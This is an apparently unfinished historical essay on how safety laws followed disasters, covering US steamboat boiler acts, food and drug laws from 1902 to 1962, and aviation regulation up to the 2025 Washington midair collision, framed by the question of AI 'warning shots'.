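# Safety regulation after disasters: the historical record and what it implies for AI

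## How a disaster becomes a safety law

Safety regulation is the body of law that sets out how people who make or run dangerous things must keep them from hurting others. It covers medicines, aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and by extension banks, whose failures destroy savings and jobs. People often say these rules are "written in blood", meaning that legislatures pass them only after a catastrophe. A similar claim in the debate about artificial intelligence is that governments will regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) only after a "warning shot", a smaller AI-caused harm or near-miss that alerts people before a much larger one.

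A disaster is a sudden event that kills many people or causes very large losses. A safety regime is a set of binding safety rules and a body that can enforce them. A legislature can pass a safety law without creating a regime, as the United States Congress did in its first attempt.

### The steamboat acts

In the early nineteenth century, the boilers of American steamboats burst often, mostly at or near docks. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) traces this to the pumps that fed the boilers water. The pumps ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat stopped, but the crew kept up steam to save time. The water level fell, and the fire heated and weakened the metal that water no longer covered. *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) puts the death toll at 273 between 1825 and 1830.

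Congress first legislated in July 1838, with the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. Under the act, a steamboat owner asked a federal district judge to appoint an inspector, then paid the inspector five dollars to examine the hull and five to examine the boilers. The act set no test, and the inspector only had to state his opinion that the boilers were "sound and fit for use". Otherwise Congress relied on punishment after the event. Crew whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour, and courts in civil suits were to presume that any explosion was the owner's fault until he showed otherwise.

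No agency ran this system, and it worked badly. Mashaw recounts complaints about it that Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, collected in 1848. Captains could shop among districts for the most lenient inspector, and inspectors competed for the fees. Juries would not convict a careless engineer of manslaughter. In ten years federal prosecutors brought eighteen cases and won nine convictions, and six of the nine convicted men escaped some or all of their penalty. Explosions killed about 1,557 people on the western rivers, the Mississippi and its tributaries, from 1839 through 1852, a total calculated from yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues compiled.

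In August 1852, the U.S. Congress passed an act that created a regulatory regime for steamboats. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors for their knowledge of steam, and they met at least once a year to write rules. Below them, local inspectors tested each high-pressure boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots and could revoke those licences. A passenger steamer could not run until the inspectors had certified it, which makes this an early case of prior approval, a rule that nobody may sell a product or run a plant until a regulator has accepted evidence of its safety. Owners still paid for inspection, but they paid the customs collector, and the inspectors drew salaries, so an inspector no longer lost money by failing a boat.

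Explosions on the western rivers killed about 149 people a year in 1845–52 and about 72 a year in 1853–60, although traffic was some 70 percent heavier in the later period. The improvement was uneven, with ten deaths in 1853 and more than a hundred in both 1859 and 1860. Steamboats also sank in collisions. Scientific American printed an inspector's count of 474 steamboat deaths for 1860, with 308 from collisions, including 300 in the loss of the *Lady Elgin* on Lake Michigan. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,100 people, in what is still the worst maritime disaster in American history.

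### Five questions to put to a safety law

The steamboat safety rules that existed before 1852 were very weak. *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, recounts that Philadelphia's authorities sent a panel's safety proposals to the state legislature, which ignored them. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and other states followed, but steamboats crossed state lines, and in 1847 a federal court refused to apply Louisiana's rules to a boat bound from New Orleans to Pittsburgh through the waters of ten states. By 1852 Congress could also learn from its own 1838 law, which had failed.

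The explosion of the *Moselle*, which killed 151 people near Cincinnati in April 1838, triggered that year's act. Accounts disagree about what triggered the 1852 act. An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, cites seven boiler explosions that killed more than 700 people in eight months. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 238 explosion deaths that Langlois and colleagues report for the western rivers in all of 1852, though it may include deaths on other waters or from fires or collisions. MaritimeQuest's *Daily Event for July 28, 2008* (2008), an enthusiast's page and a weak source, names the loss of the *Henry Clay*, which killed more than eighty people within sight of New York on 28 July 1852.

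At least part of each steamboat law had been drafted before the disaster that got it passed. The Senate had already passed a steamboat bill when the *Moselle* blew up. The 1852 act has more than forty sections, and a Senate committee had recommended many of its technical provisions in 1840.

Regulatory lag is the time from the triggering event to a rule in force. It may look short only because it is measured from the last disaster instead of the first. From the *Moselle* to the October deadline for new licences, the lag was under six months. From the *Henry Clay*, it was five months on the Mississippi and Ohio and seven elsewhere. But the *Aetna* had exploded in New York harbour in 1824, killing thirteen, and a House committee had reported a bill that failed because of the volume of other business. Counted from the *Aetna*, the lag was fourteen years to any federal law and almost twenty-nine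 to one that worked.

Rollback, the later repeal, weakening or delay of a safety rule, was limited for steamboats. The 1838 act had required iron rods or chains instead of hemp ropes to connect the wheel and rudder. The rods and chains made boats hard to steer, and the U.S. Congress sensibly dropped the requirement in 1843. In January 1853 Congress also let inspectors give blameless owners ninety more days to comply. The regime survived these changes. Congress passed another steamboat act in 1871, and federal inspectors continued their work until the Coast Guard took over their functions in the 1940s.

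### From the event to the statute

Two political scientists supply most of the vocabulary for what happens between a disaster and a law. One of them, John Kingdon, described policymaking in a 1984 book as three mostly separate streams. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises them as a stream of problems competing for attention, a stream of policies proposed as solutions, and a stream of politics, meaning who holds office, what interest groups want and what politicians take the public mood to be. When the three line up, a policy window opens, a short period in which a proposal can pass. Statistics about a problem are often not enough to open one without a further push.

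Kingdon called one such push a focusing event, and Thomas Birkland later defined the term precisely enough to study such events. He defines a potential focusing event as sudden and relatively rare. It harms a definable place or community, or reveals that one could be harmed in the future. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can know beforehand whether an event will draw much attention, and many disasters do not.

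The first step towards a safety law is attention, which depends more on shock than on risk. In 1840 steamboat owners protested to Congress, without success, that their boats were getting safer and that sailing ships drowned far more people. Langlois and colleagues find that steamboats were indeed getting safer, in that the risk of dying in an explosion, per mile travelled, had been falling since the 1820s. A single disaster is often not enough to prompt action, however. Research reviewed by DeLeo and colleagues suggests that opportunities to change policy tend to arise after experience with a problem has accumulated, which fits the fourteen years between the *Aetna* explosion and the first act.

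Then someone has to press for a law. *Lessons of Disaster* (Birkland, 2006) lists advocacy groups among the conditions for turning awareness into policy, along with media attention, an issue that matters to much of the public, and existing policy ideas. Presidents Jackson and Van Buren both asked Congress for steamboat legislation, and in 1844 an association of engineers in Cincinnati petitioned for a licensing system. Eastern shipowners tended to oppose the 1852 bill, but western owners wanted the inspection system changed.

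There is little time to pass a law after a disaster, so a proposal has to be ready beforehand. An earlier disaster can help produce that proposal even if it led to no law itself. After the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed some sixty people near Memphis in 1830, Congress passed no law, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study boilers. Between 1831 and 1836 its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. The 1852 steamboat act drew on the consensus that such work had built among engineers.

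A vote can then come quickly, even on a bill that has been stuck for years. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law (Birkland, *After Disaster*, 1997). The steamboat inspectors, by contrast, drafted twenty-eight sections of amendments to their own statute in 1856, partly to bring in the ferries and tugs that Congress had exempted. Committees reported favourably, but Congress had still not acted by 1860. The inspectors had the expertise and the draft, but with explosions down and a civil war coming, they had no opportunity to get the amendments passed.

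The 1852 act was implemented successfully, unlike the 1838 act. Early in 1853, for example, the Cincinnati inspectors investigated a collision in fog and suspended the pilots for not sounding their bells and whistles as the new rules required. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law does not prove that anyone has learned from a disaster, since many such laws only send more money to existing programmes. A law may also miss the problem that the disaster exposed. Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009) gives the example of the law that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress moved the federal emergency management agency into a new security department, although the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had been reasonably well organised. He argues that the move left the country less able to deal with natural disasters.

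### Five sequences

Rules after a disaster are the sequence that the proverb describes, and the steamboat acts belong to it. Four others are possible.

A near-miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did little or no harm. It can still meet Birkland's definition, which allows for events that only reveal a possible harm, but there are no victims or grieving families to keep the matter in the news. An exposé is a publication or disclosure that reveals an existing harm or danger and starts a demand for rules. The harm may have gone on quietly for decades before it suddenly became news. Legislators can also write rules before any harm occurs, based on a forecast or an analogy, but then the pressure for rules must come from something other than an event.

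Finally, a disaster may bring no lasting reform, either because no law passes or because a law's main requirements are later rolled back. In Britain, for example, factory boiler explosions killed many people and led to government inquiries and frequent demands for action, but never to a system of regular inspection (Bartrip 1980, *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*).

How a case is classified can depend on the last year considered. In 1837, American steamboats would have counted as a clear case of disaster without reform.

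### Why "after" does not mean "because of"

The House passed the 1838 bill after the *Moselle* exploded, and the explosion very likely explains the timing. It explains less of the content, since the Senate had acted first and two presidents had asked for a law. If the explosion caused the act, then Congress would have passed no law, or a later or weaker one, without it, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

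When accidents are common, it is harder to tell from timing alone whether a disaster led to a law. According to Langlois and colleagues, boilers on the western rivers exploded sixteen times in 1852, about once every three weeks. A steamboat law passed on almost any day that year would have come soon after an explosion, whatever the reasons for passing it.

Judging what a law achieved runs into the same difficulty. Explosions on those rivers killed 282 people in 1838, 74 in 1839 and 31 in 1841, but when Langlois and colleagues allowed for the long-run trend, they found no detectable effect from the first act. Legislatures tend to act after unusually bad years, which are usually followed by better ones even without a new law.

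The same test gives much stronger evidence for the 1852 act. Explosions in 1853 ran at less than a quarter of the rate that the earlier trend predicted, and the effect disappeared when the researchers set the law's date to 1848 or 1850 instead. But by 1860 explosions were running at nearly 60 percent of the predicted rate, and better pumps and water gauges had come into wide use just before the act, so the law was probably not the only cause of the drop. In *The New Steamboat Law*, a letter in Scientific American, one of the act's backers claimed that not one passenger had died on the Mississippi system in its first seven months. The inspectors reported a 75 percent fall in deaths in the first year and declined to say whether the law or luck had caused it.

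A list of famous safety laws cannot show how often disasters lead to laws, because it leaves out every disaster that led to nothing. Such a list would include the *Moselle* but not the roughly 135 boiler explosions on the western rivers from 1839 through 1851, few of them on the same scale, during which Congress passed no major steamboat safety law. The list would also omit Britain's factory boilers. Bartrip repeats another historian's complaint that the profession has studied successful reforms and neglected the failures. To find the true rate, researchers have to start from a list of disasters, as some statistical studies do, and count how many were followed by a law.

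## American food and drug law, 1902 to 1962

The United States built its federal controls on medicines through laws passed in 1902, 1906, 1938 and 1962, each after a scandal or a poisoning. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, list the scandal of 1906 and the birth defects that preceded the 1962 law among the crises that scholars credit with new regulation. They complain that this belief "remains virtually unexamined" (quoted in Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017, *Recalibrating risk*). A crisis might supply the idea for a law, the votes to pass it, or its requirements, and what it supplied varied across these four cases.

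### The antitoxin deaths of 1901

In 1901 doctors treated diphtheria with antitoxin, a serum from horses' blood containing antibodies that neutralised the toxin that made patients ill. Local establishments produced it "with no central or uniform controls", according to the Food and Drug Administration's history *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products*. The St Louis Board of Health made its own. One of its horses, Jim, who had retired from pulling a milk wagon, had yielded more than thirty quarts of antitoxin by the time he caught tetanus.

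That autumn a five-year-old girl died of tetanus in the city hospital, and health officials traced the infection to antitoxin she had received as a precaution. The city had destroyed the horse, but investigators concluded that two officials had let some of his contaminated serum be distributed. Thirteen children died in all. Soon afterwards nine children in New Jersey died from contaminated smallpox vaccine.

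The Medical Society of the District of Columbia proposed what became the Biologics Control Act, with help from the Hygienic Laboratory, a federal public-health laboratory. Congress passed it quickly, and President Theodore Roosevelt signed it on 1 July 1902, less than a year after the deaths. The act required anyone who made or sold vaccines, serums or antitoxins in interstate commerce to have a licence, which USP's *1902 Biologics Control Act* describes as annual. The Hygienic Laboratory enforced the act, and between 1903 and 1907 the government set standards and licensed manufacturers.

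Congress clearly passed the law because of the deaths. The FDA suggests there had been little but talk of a law before 1901, so the deaths may also have turned a vague idea into a proposal. Doctors and laboratory scientists supplied the law's content, which suited the failure because the danger had arisen where the serum was made. But the law was limited to interstate commerce, so it would not obviously have covered serum that a city made and used for its own residents.

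### The exposés and the two acts of 1906

The acts of 1906 had several causes. Harvey Washington Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, had campaigned for a national food and drug law for years. In October 1905 the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams began a series in *Collier's* magazine on patent medicines, secret-formula remedies that often contained alcohol or opiates and that firms sold directly to the public. Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a novel about immigrant workers in Chicago's meatpacking plants, came out as a book in February 1906. Sinclair wanted readers to care about the workers, but they were alarmed about the meat instead.

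Roosevelt signed both acts on 30 June. The Meat Inspection Act put federal inspectors into slaughterhouses to examine animals before and after slaughter. The Pure Food and Drugs Act was much weaker. It banned adulterated and misbranded food and drugs from interstate commerce but left the government to find offenders once the goods were on sale. If a drug contained any of twelve listed substances, mostly narcotics, its label had to state the amount. Manufacturers did not have to test a drug or show it to anyone before selling it.

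Wiley thought it would be enough for government chemists to test products and explain the violations to the makers, who would then comply (Junod 2018, *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*).

The Senate passed the food and drugs bill in the same month that Sinclair's book appeared, so the book can help explain the House vote in June but hardly the Senate's. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, by Law and Libecap, finds several causes. Some producers wanted a law that would handicap their competitors, and reformers wanted consumers to be able to trust what they bought. The muckraking press and its allies in the bureaucracy mattered chiefly for the timing. The exposés therefore won votes for a drug bill whose idea and content were already old. They affected the meat law more directly, because federal inspection addressed the conditions Sinclair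 had described.

The drug act did not cover cosmetics, medical devices or advertising, and it did not ban drugs for being harmful. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, explains that a lethal drug was legal if it met its own standard of strength and carried no false label. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the ban on false labels did not cover claims that a medicine cured a disease. Congress amended the act the next year to ban "false and fraudulent" claims, but this meant that prosecutors had to prove fraud. A jury acquitted the maker of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold for diabetes. The weed was harmless, but a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die.

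### A bill stalled from 1933

The next law also began with an exposé. In 1933 Arthur Kallet and Frederick Schlink published *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs*, a best-seller about dangerous and fraudulent consumer products. Rexford Tugwell, the new Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, knew both men. He asked the head of the FDA, which had grown out of Wiley's bureau, whether the 1906 act was as weak as its critics claimed. The FDA head said it was, and Tugwell got President Franklin Roosevelt's permission to have it rewritten. Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the new bill, calls himself "a biased judge" in his account of these events.

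The FDA worked like a police force, detecting violations after they happened, and the drafters decided early on to strengthen the law within that framework, as they had been instructed. Cavers thought a licensing system would protect consumers much better, but that Congress would never have accepted one and the science might not be ready for it. The bill that Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced on 12 June 1933 would have let the FDA act against drugs that were dangerous when used as directed, but would not have required anyone to establish a drug's safety before selling it.

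The law barred the FDA from spending money to lobby Congress, so its staff assembled an exhibition of harmful products that were legal under the 1906 act. A columnist named it the "Chamber of Horrors". The exhibition attracted some notice, partly because the industries attacked it furiously, but most of the public never heard of the bill. Magazines that had fought for the 1906 act were now silent or hostile, which Cavers blames on their fear of losing advertising. In five years the *New York Times* seems to have put the bill on its front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

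Three disputes held the bill up:

- **Seizures.** When the FDA believed a product was dangerous or a gross fraud, it seized stocks in many places at once, and the maker had to defend the product in each court. Drug companies wanted a limit of one seizure for most misbranded goods. In 1935 the Senate voted for such a limit by 44 to 29.
- **Advertising.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which policed business practices, already had authority over advertising and lobbied hard to keep it. The commission could do little more than order an advertiser to stop. The bill died in 1936 when the House voted by 190 to 70 against giving the FDA even a share of this authority.
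- **Court review.** Apple growers sprayed their fruit with lead and arsenic, and the bill would have given legal force to limits on the residue. The growers wanted judges to be free to reject the scientific findings behind those limits.

The Senate passed the bill again in March 1937, and the House had still not acted when that year's regular session closed.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a valuable new drug against bacterial infection. The S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, wanted to sell it as a liquid and dissolved it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company's pharmacist checked the mixture for appearance, flavour and fragrance. According to Cavers, animal tests, or even a search of the published literature, would have shown that the solvent could kill.

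Patients took the medicine for complaints ranging from sore throats to gonorrhoea. Cavers, writing within months of the new law, estimated that it killed at least 73 people and perhaps more than 90. Later accounts, such as The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, put the toll at 105, including 34 children.

After the American Medical Association raised the alarm in October 1937, the FDA sent out almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining stock of Massengill's elixir. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA could legally seize the product because it was misbranded. An "elixir" is by definition a solution in alcohol, and this one contained no alcohol. Selling a poison without testing it broke no federal law. The label did not mention the solvent, diethylene glycol, but the 1906 act did not require it to. If Massengill had called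 its product a "solution", the FDA would have had no grounds for seizing it.

### What the deaths added to the bill

Cavers, who had helped to draft the stalled bill, wrote that the deaths might well have happened even if any of its versions from 1933 onwards had been law, although the FDA could then have seized the drug for being dangerous.

Copeland therefore introduced a separate bill in the short session of Congress that autumn. It would have barred any drug "not generally recognized as safe" from interstate commerce until the Secretary of Agriculture found that the drug was not unsafe. The Senate passed this bill without debate in May 1938. A House committee added a fuller version, drafted by Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky, to the main bill, and that version became law.

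The new clause required a form of prior approval. Before selling a new drug, a company had to send the government its safety studies, the drug's full composition, a description of how it was made, samples as required and the proposed label. The Secretary could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or failed to show that the drug was safe, or if the manufacturing was unreliable. If he did nothing, the company could begin selling after sixty days, though he could extend this to 180 days when his staff needed longer. He could also suspend a drug later if new evidence showed it to be unsafe. The company now had to produce the evidence before sale, whereas under the 1906 act the government had to prove its case after the drug was on sale.

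The deaths had little effect on the other disputes. In March 1938, five months after the alarm, Congress settled the fight over advertising in the FTC's favour. On 1 June the House passed the main bill with a provision on court review that largely suited the apple growers. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, had warned that keeping the 1906 act would be better than passing the bill in that form. A conference of the two chambers then softened the provision, and Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June. The clause on new drugs took effect at once, about eight months after the alarm, and most of the rest took effect a year later.

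The idea of a new law thus came from the exposés and the FDA's own complaints, and most of the text came from the drafters of 1933. How much the deaths helped the law pass is less certain. The FDA's article *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* claims only that they "hastened" the act. Cavers saw little reason at any point to doubt that some law would pass, because the industries feared that blocking legislation entirely would cost them the public's trust. They wanted a weak law instead. The deaths most clearly affected the law's content, since none of the main bills introduced before the deaths had required companies to submit new drugs for review.

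Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote the 2007 article, gives the FDA a larger part in his book *Reputation and Power* (2010). A former FDA employee summarises the book's argument in a review for the magazine Asterisk. The agency had wanted the power to approve drugs for some time before 1937. The deaths received limited news coverage, partly because most of the victims were African-American men, whom the press largely ignored. Public sympathy grew only after a government report drew attention to the death of a young white girl. On this view, the FDA and its allies in Congress used the deaths to argue for the approval power it had wanted.

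This is compatible with Cavers's account if the FDA wanted prior approval but left it out of the 1933 bill because it saw no chance of getting it. It also helps explain the uneven result. A poisoning by an untested drug was a strong argument for testing drugs, but it had no bearing on who should regulate advertising or how much lead residue to allow on apples.

### Thalidomide and the amendments of 1962

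Thalidomide was a sedative popular in Europe, where doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. In September 1960 an American company, Merrell, applied to sell it in the United States as Kevadon. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA. As a graduate student in 1937, she had worked on the animal experiments that identified the poisonous ingredient in Elixir Sulfanilamide.

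Under the 1938 act, Merrell could start selling thalidomide after sixty days unless the FDA objected. Each time the company submitted evidence of safety, Kelsey found it incomplete, which restarted the sixty days. The Milbank Memorial Fund recounts that in late 1961, when she still had not approved the application, doctors connected the drug with a wave of severe birth defects across Europe. Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962.

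Thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. The usual count for the United States is seventeen. The United States avoided most of the harm because the main safeguard of the 1938 act worked, but the American cases exposed a gap in that safeguard. The act allowed the government to exempt drugs that qualified experts were using experimentally, and Merrell had used this exemption to distribute thalidomide to more than a thousand doctors, who gave it to their patients.

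Meanwhile, Congress was already considering a bill to change the drug laws, which had begun as an effort to lower drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on prices in December 1959. During the hearings he also became concerned with whether drugs worked. The law required evidence only of safety, so a company could charge a great deal for a new drug that was no better than an old one, or that did not work at all. His bill would have required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to license their patents to competitors after three years. The FDA had helped to draft reforms, but by the summer of 1962 they were making little progress.

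On 15 July the *Washington Post* published Morton Mintz's article about Kelsey, the "heroine" at the FDA who had kept thalidomide off the market. Asterisk reports that, according to Carpenter, Kefauver's subcommittee staff had leaked the story to rescue the legislation. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in October. *Letters to Dr. Kelsey* (Warsh 2018) draws on the thousands of letters the public sent her and places their alarm among other fears of science that year, about fallout from atomic tests and about the pesticides in Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*.

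The amendments addressed the weakness in the law that thalidomide had exposed. They gave the FDA power over clinical research, including a general requirement that researchers obtain patients' consent, and they ended approval by default, so a company now had to wait for the FDA to approve its drug. But their most important requirement, proof of efficacy, had little to do with the disaster. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative and would probably have passed an efficacy test. Efficacy trials can also reveal side effects, but they would have revealed the birth defects only if the patients had included women in early pregnancy.

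Congress therefore passed the bill because of thalidomide, although the bill's idea and main content came from an inquiry into prices. It left out the compulsory licensing of patents, the part aimed most directly at prices. The news about thalidomide made it hard to vote against stricter testing, but it gave nobody a new reason to weaken drug patents.

The efficacy rule changed medicine more than any other part of the four laws. The FDA used it to remove ineffective drugs that it had approved before 1962 and to make randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, the normal test of a new medicine. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the amendments had cost patients more than they saved. From the 1980s, people with AIDS and cancer pressed for faster access to drugs, and the FDA began to approve some on fewer trials, or on early signs of benefit such as a laboratory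 measurement. Companies must still provide evidence that a new drug is safe and effective before they can sell it.

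## Aviation and private spaceflight

The leaders of American aviation asked for a federal regulator in the 1920s, whereas American drug makers spent much of the 1930s resisting new federal powers. Most later air-safety laws followed crashes. In private spaceflight, Congress has largely forbidden regulators, until something has gone wrong, from making rules to protect the people on board.

### The Air Commerce Act of 1926

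In the early 1920s, pilots needed no federal licence to carry passengers, and the federal government did not inspect their aeroplanes. *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, a history by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recounts that people with commercial interests in air transport feared a disaster and pressed for safety standards. The FAA (2012) adds that industry leaders thought the aeroplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. The FAA may be inclined to describe its own origins this way, but the motive is plausible because a stunt pilot's crash could frighten away a careful airline's passengers, insurers and investors.

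Small crashes were common enough to make that fear reasonable, but a military accident had the most influence on the timing of federal regulation. In September 1925 the navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm over Ohio, killing fourteen men, and Colonel Billy Mitchell accused the War and Navy Departments of criminal negligence. President Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, chiefly to address the dispute over military aviation. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*, the board also recommended that the federal government inspect and certify aircraft and license pilots. Congress had already been considering civil aviation bills for several years, so the airship's loss led a prominent board to support an existing proposal.

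President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. It told the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, issue airworthiness certificates for aircraft and investigate accidents (FAA, 2020). Certification was a form of prior approval that new drugs did not require until twelve years later. But the Secretary also had to "foster air commerce", so the same department both promoted and regulated the industry.

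### Senator Cutting's death and the act of 1938

On 6 May 1935, a Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) airliner crashed in bad weather near Atlanta, Missouri. Five of the eight people aboard died, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Bureau of Air Commerce, then the federal aviation regulator, blamed the Weather Bureau's forecast and misjudgments by the pilot and TWA's ground staff. A Senate committee under Royal Copeland blamed faulty navigational aids. The Bureau of Air Commerce ran those aids, so it had investigated an accident that its own equipment may have helped cause.

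Time reported that witnesses at the committee's 1936 hearings condemned the bureau almost unanimously for five days, and that a Senate investigator accused it of economising "to a hazardous extent". According to the FAA's chronology, as reproduced on the website AIReform, the controversy gave "impetus" to the 1938 act.

It is hard to credit the crash with more than that, because a federal commission had already recommended an independent aviation regulator in January 1935, four months before Cutting died. The airlines also wanted the government to protect them from ruinous competition. Time's *Transport* (1938) describes two bills that made little headway for years while the Post Office and the Commerce Department stood to lose political influence. In the winter of 1936–37, five major crashes in two months brought some 200 aviation leaders to an emergency conference in Washington. Time's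 *Transport* called these the grimmest two months in American flying history, but even they did not lead to a law that year.

In June 1938, just over three years after the crash, the U.S. Congress passed the *1938 Civil Aeronautics Act*, which created a Civil Aeronautics Authority to regulate safety, routes and fares. The act also set up a separate Air Safety Board to investigate accidents, which addressed the main complaint about the Cutting inquiry. President Roosevelt abolished that board in 1940 and gave its work to the body that wrote the safety rules. In 1966 Congress again created a board to investigate crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend changes but cannot order them.

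### The Grand Canyon collision and the act of 1958

On the morning of 30 June 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United Airlines DC-7 left Los Angeles within minutes of each other and collided over the Grand Canyon. All 128 people aboard the two planes died. It was the first American airline accident to kill more than a hundred people. Both aircraft were in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. A controller had position reports showing that the two would cross the same line at the same altitude at about the same time, but he had no duty to warn them.

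The government already knew that it had too little air traffic control. Radar covered only a small part of the country, and controllers elsewhere estimated aircraft positions from radio reports. In December 1955 a government study group warned that the risk of midair collisions was critical. President Eisenhower then appointed Edward Curtis, an Eastman Kodak executive, to plan a new system, and Curtis was already at work when the two airliners collided.

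Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency in May 1957. Congress first set up a temporary board to modernise the airways. In April 1958 an Air Force jet hit an airliner near Las Vegas, killing 49 people, and in May another military jet hit an airliner over Maryland, killing 12. The next day, Senator Mike Monroney of Oklahoma introduced a bill to create the independent agency, and Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August.

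The Federal Aviation Act came twenty-six months after the Grand Canyon collision but only three months after the one over Maryland. The Grand Canyon accident involved two civil aircraft, and more radar and controllers could have addressed the problem. The later collisions involved military jets, which strengthened the case for a single agency to manage airspace for both civil and military aircraft. The act gave that responsibility to the new Federal Aviation Agency, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration.

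### The 737 MAX and the reform of 2020

For the next sixty years, Congress mostly amended this regime after crashes. After a 2009 accident near Buffalo, for example, it required airline co-pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience. The two 737 MAX crashes were more awkward because the regulator had examined and approved the aircraft.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both times, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manual. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and its staff did not fully understand what MCAS could do.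 Just over three weeks before the first crash, a new law had pushed the FAA to delegate more.

The first 737 MAX crash could have served as a warning. After it, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the design might cause about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

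Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020 as part of a large spending bill. The act required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that could change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot. It also required the FAA to approve the company employees who did certification work on its behalf, and set penalties for managers who pressured them. These provisions matched what had gone wrong quite closely. The act also barred the FAA from certifying aircraft without a modern cockpit alert system after two years. Congress partly rolled this back in December 2022, when it exempted two new versions of the 737 MAX that had missed the deadline, in return for other safety improvements.

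### The Washington collision of 2025

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines jet approaching Reagan National Airport, outside Washington. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died.

There had been ample warning. In records from October 2021 to December 2024, NTSB investigators found 15,214 occasions on which an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. American aviation has had a system for reporting near-misses since the 1970s, after the crash of TWA Flight 514, so the information was available. But the FAA had not moved the helicopter route, which at one point could leave about 75 feet between a helicopter and a landing aircraft.

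A remedy was also available. Aircraft in busy airspace must broadcast their position through equipment called ADS-B Out. The FAA does not require the receiver, ADS-B In, which shows pilots the aircraft around them, though the NTSB has recommended it since 2008 (CBS News, *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*, 2026). The NTSB's modelling suggests that an alert system based on ADS-B could have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision (UA.News, *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment*, 2026). The airliner's existing collision-warning system worked properly but was designed not to give manoeuvring instructions at such a low altitude.

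The FAA could make some changes without Congress. It took steps to keep helicopters and airliners apart around the airport and barred controllers from relying solely on pilots to see and avoid each other, according to an Associated Press report published by NDTV, *US Congress Agrees On Civilian Plane Locator Mandate After 2025 Midair Collision*.

Legislation has been slower, largely because of the military. The helicopter had been flying with its ADS-B Out switched off, a practice the Army justified on security grounds. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would have required ADS-B In on civil and military flights in busy airspace. The Pentagon withdrew its support, and the bill failed in the House by one vote. The House then passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, which the ROTOR Act's main Senate backers opposed as too weak. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Presses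 Congress for DCA Safety Bill* that by late July 2026 the NTSB was urging Congress to reconcile the two bills.

On 17 November 2026 the leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out. The military provisions were still under negotiation, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026), and neither chamber had voted on a joint text. The ROTOR Act would give operators until the end of 2031 to fit the equipment. If the final law keeps that date, the requirement will take full effect almost seven years after the collision and twenty-three years after the NTSB first recommended it.

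### Private spaceflight: rules only after harm

In 2004 SpaceShipOne became the first privately built craft to carry a person into space. That November the House voted 269 to 120 for a bill to regulate the new industry (NASA Watch, 2004), and the bill became law in December.

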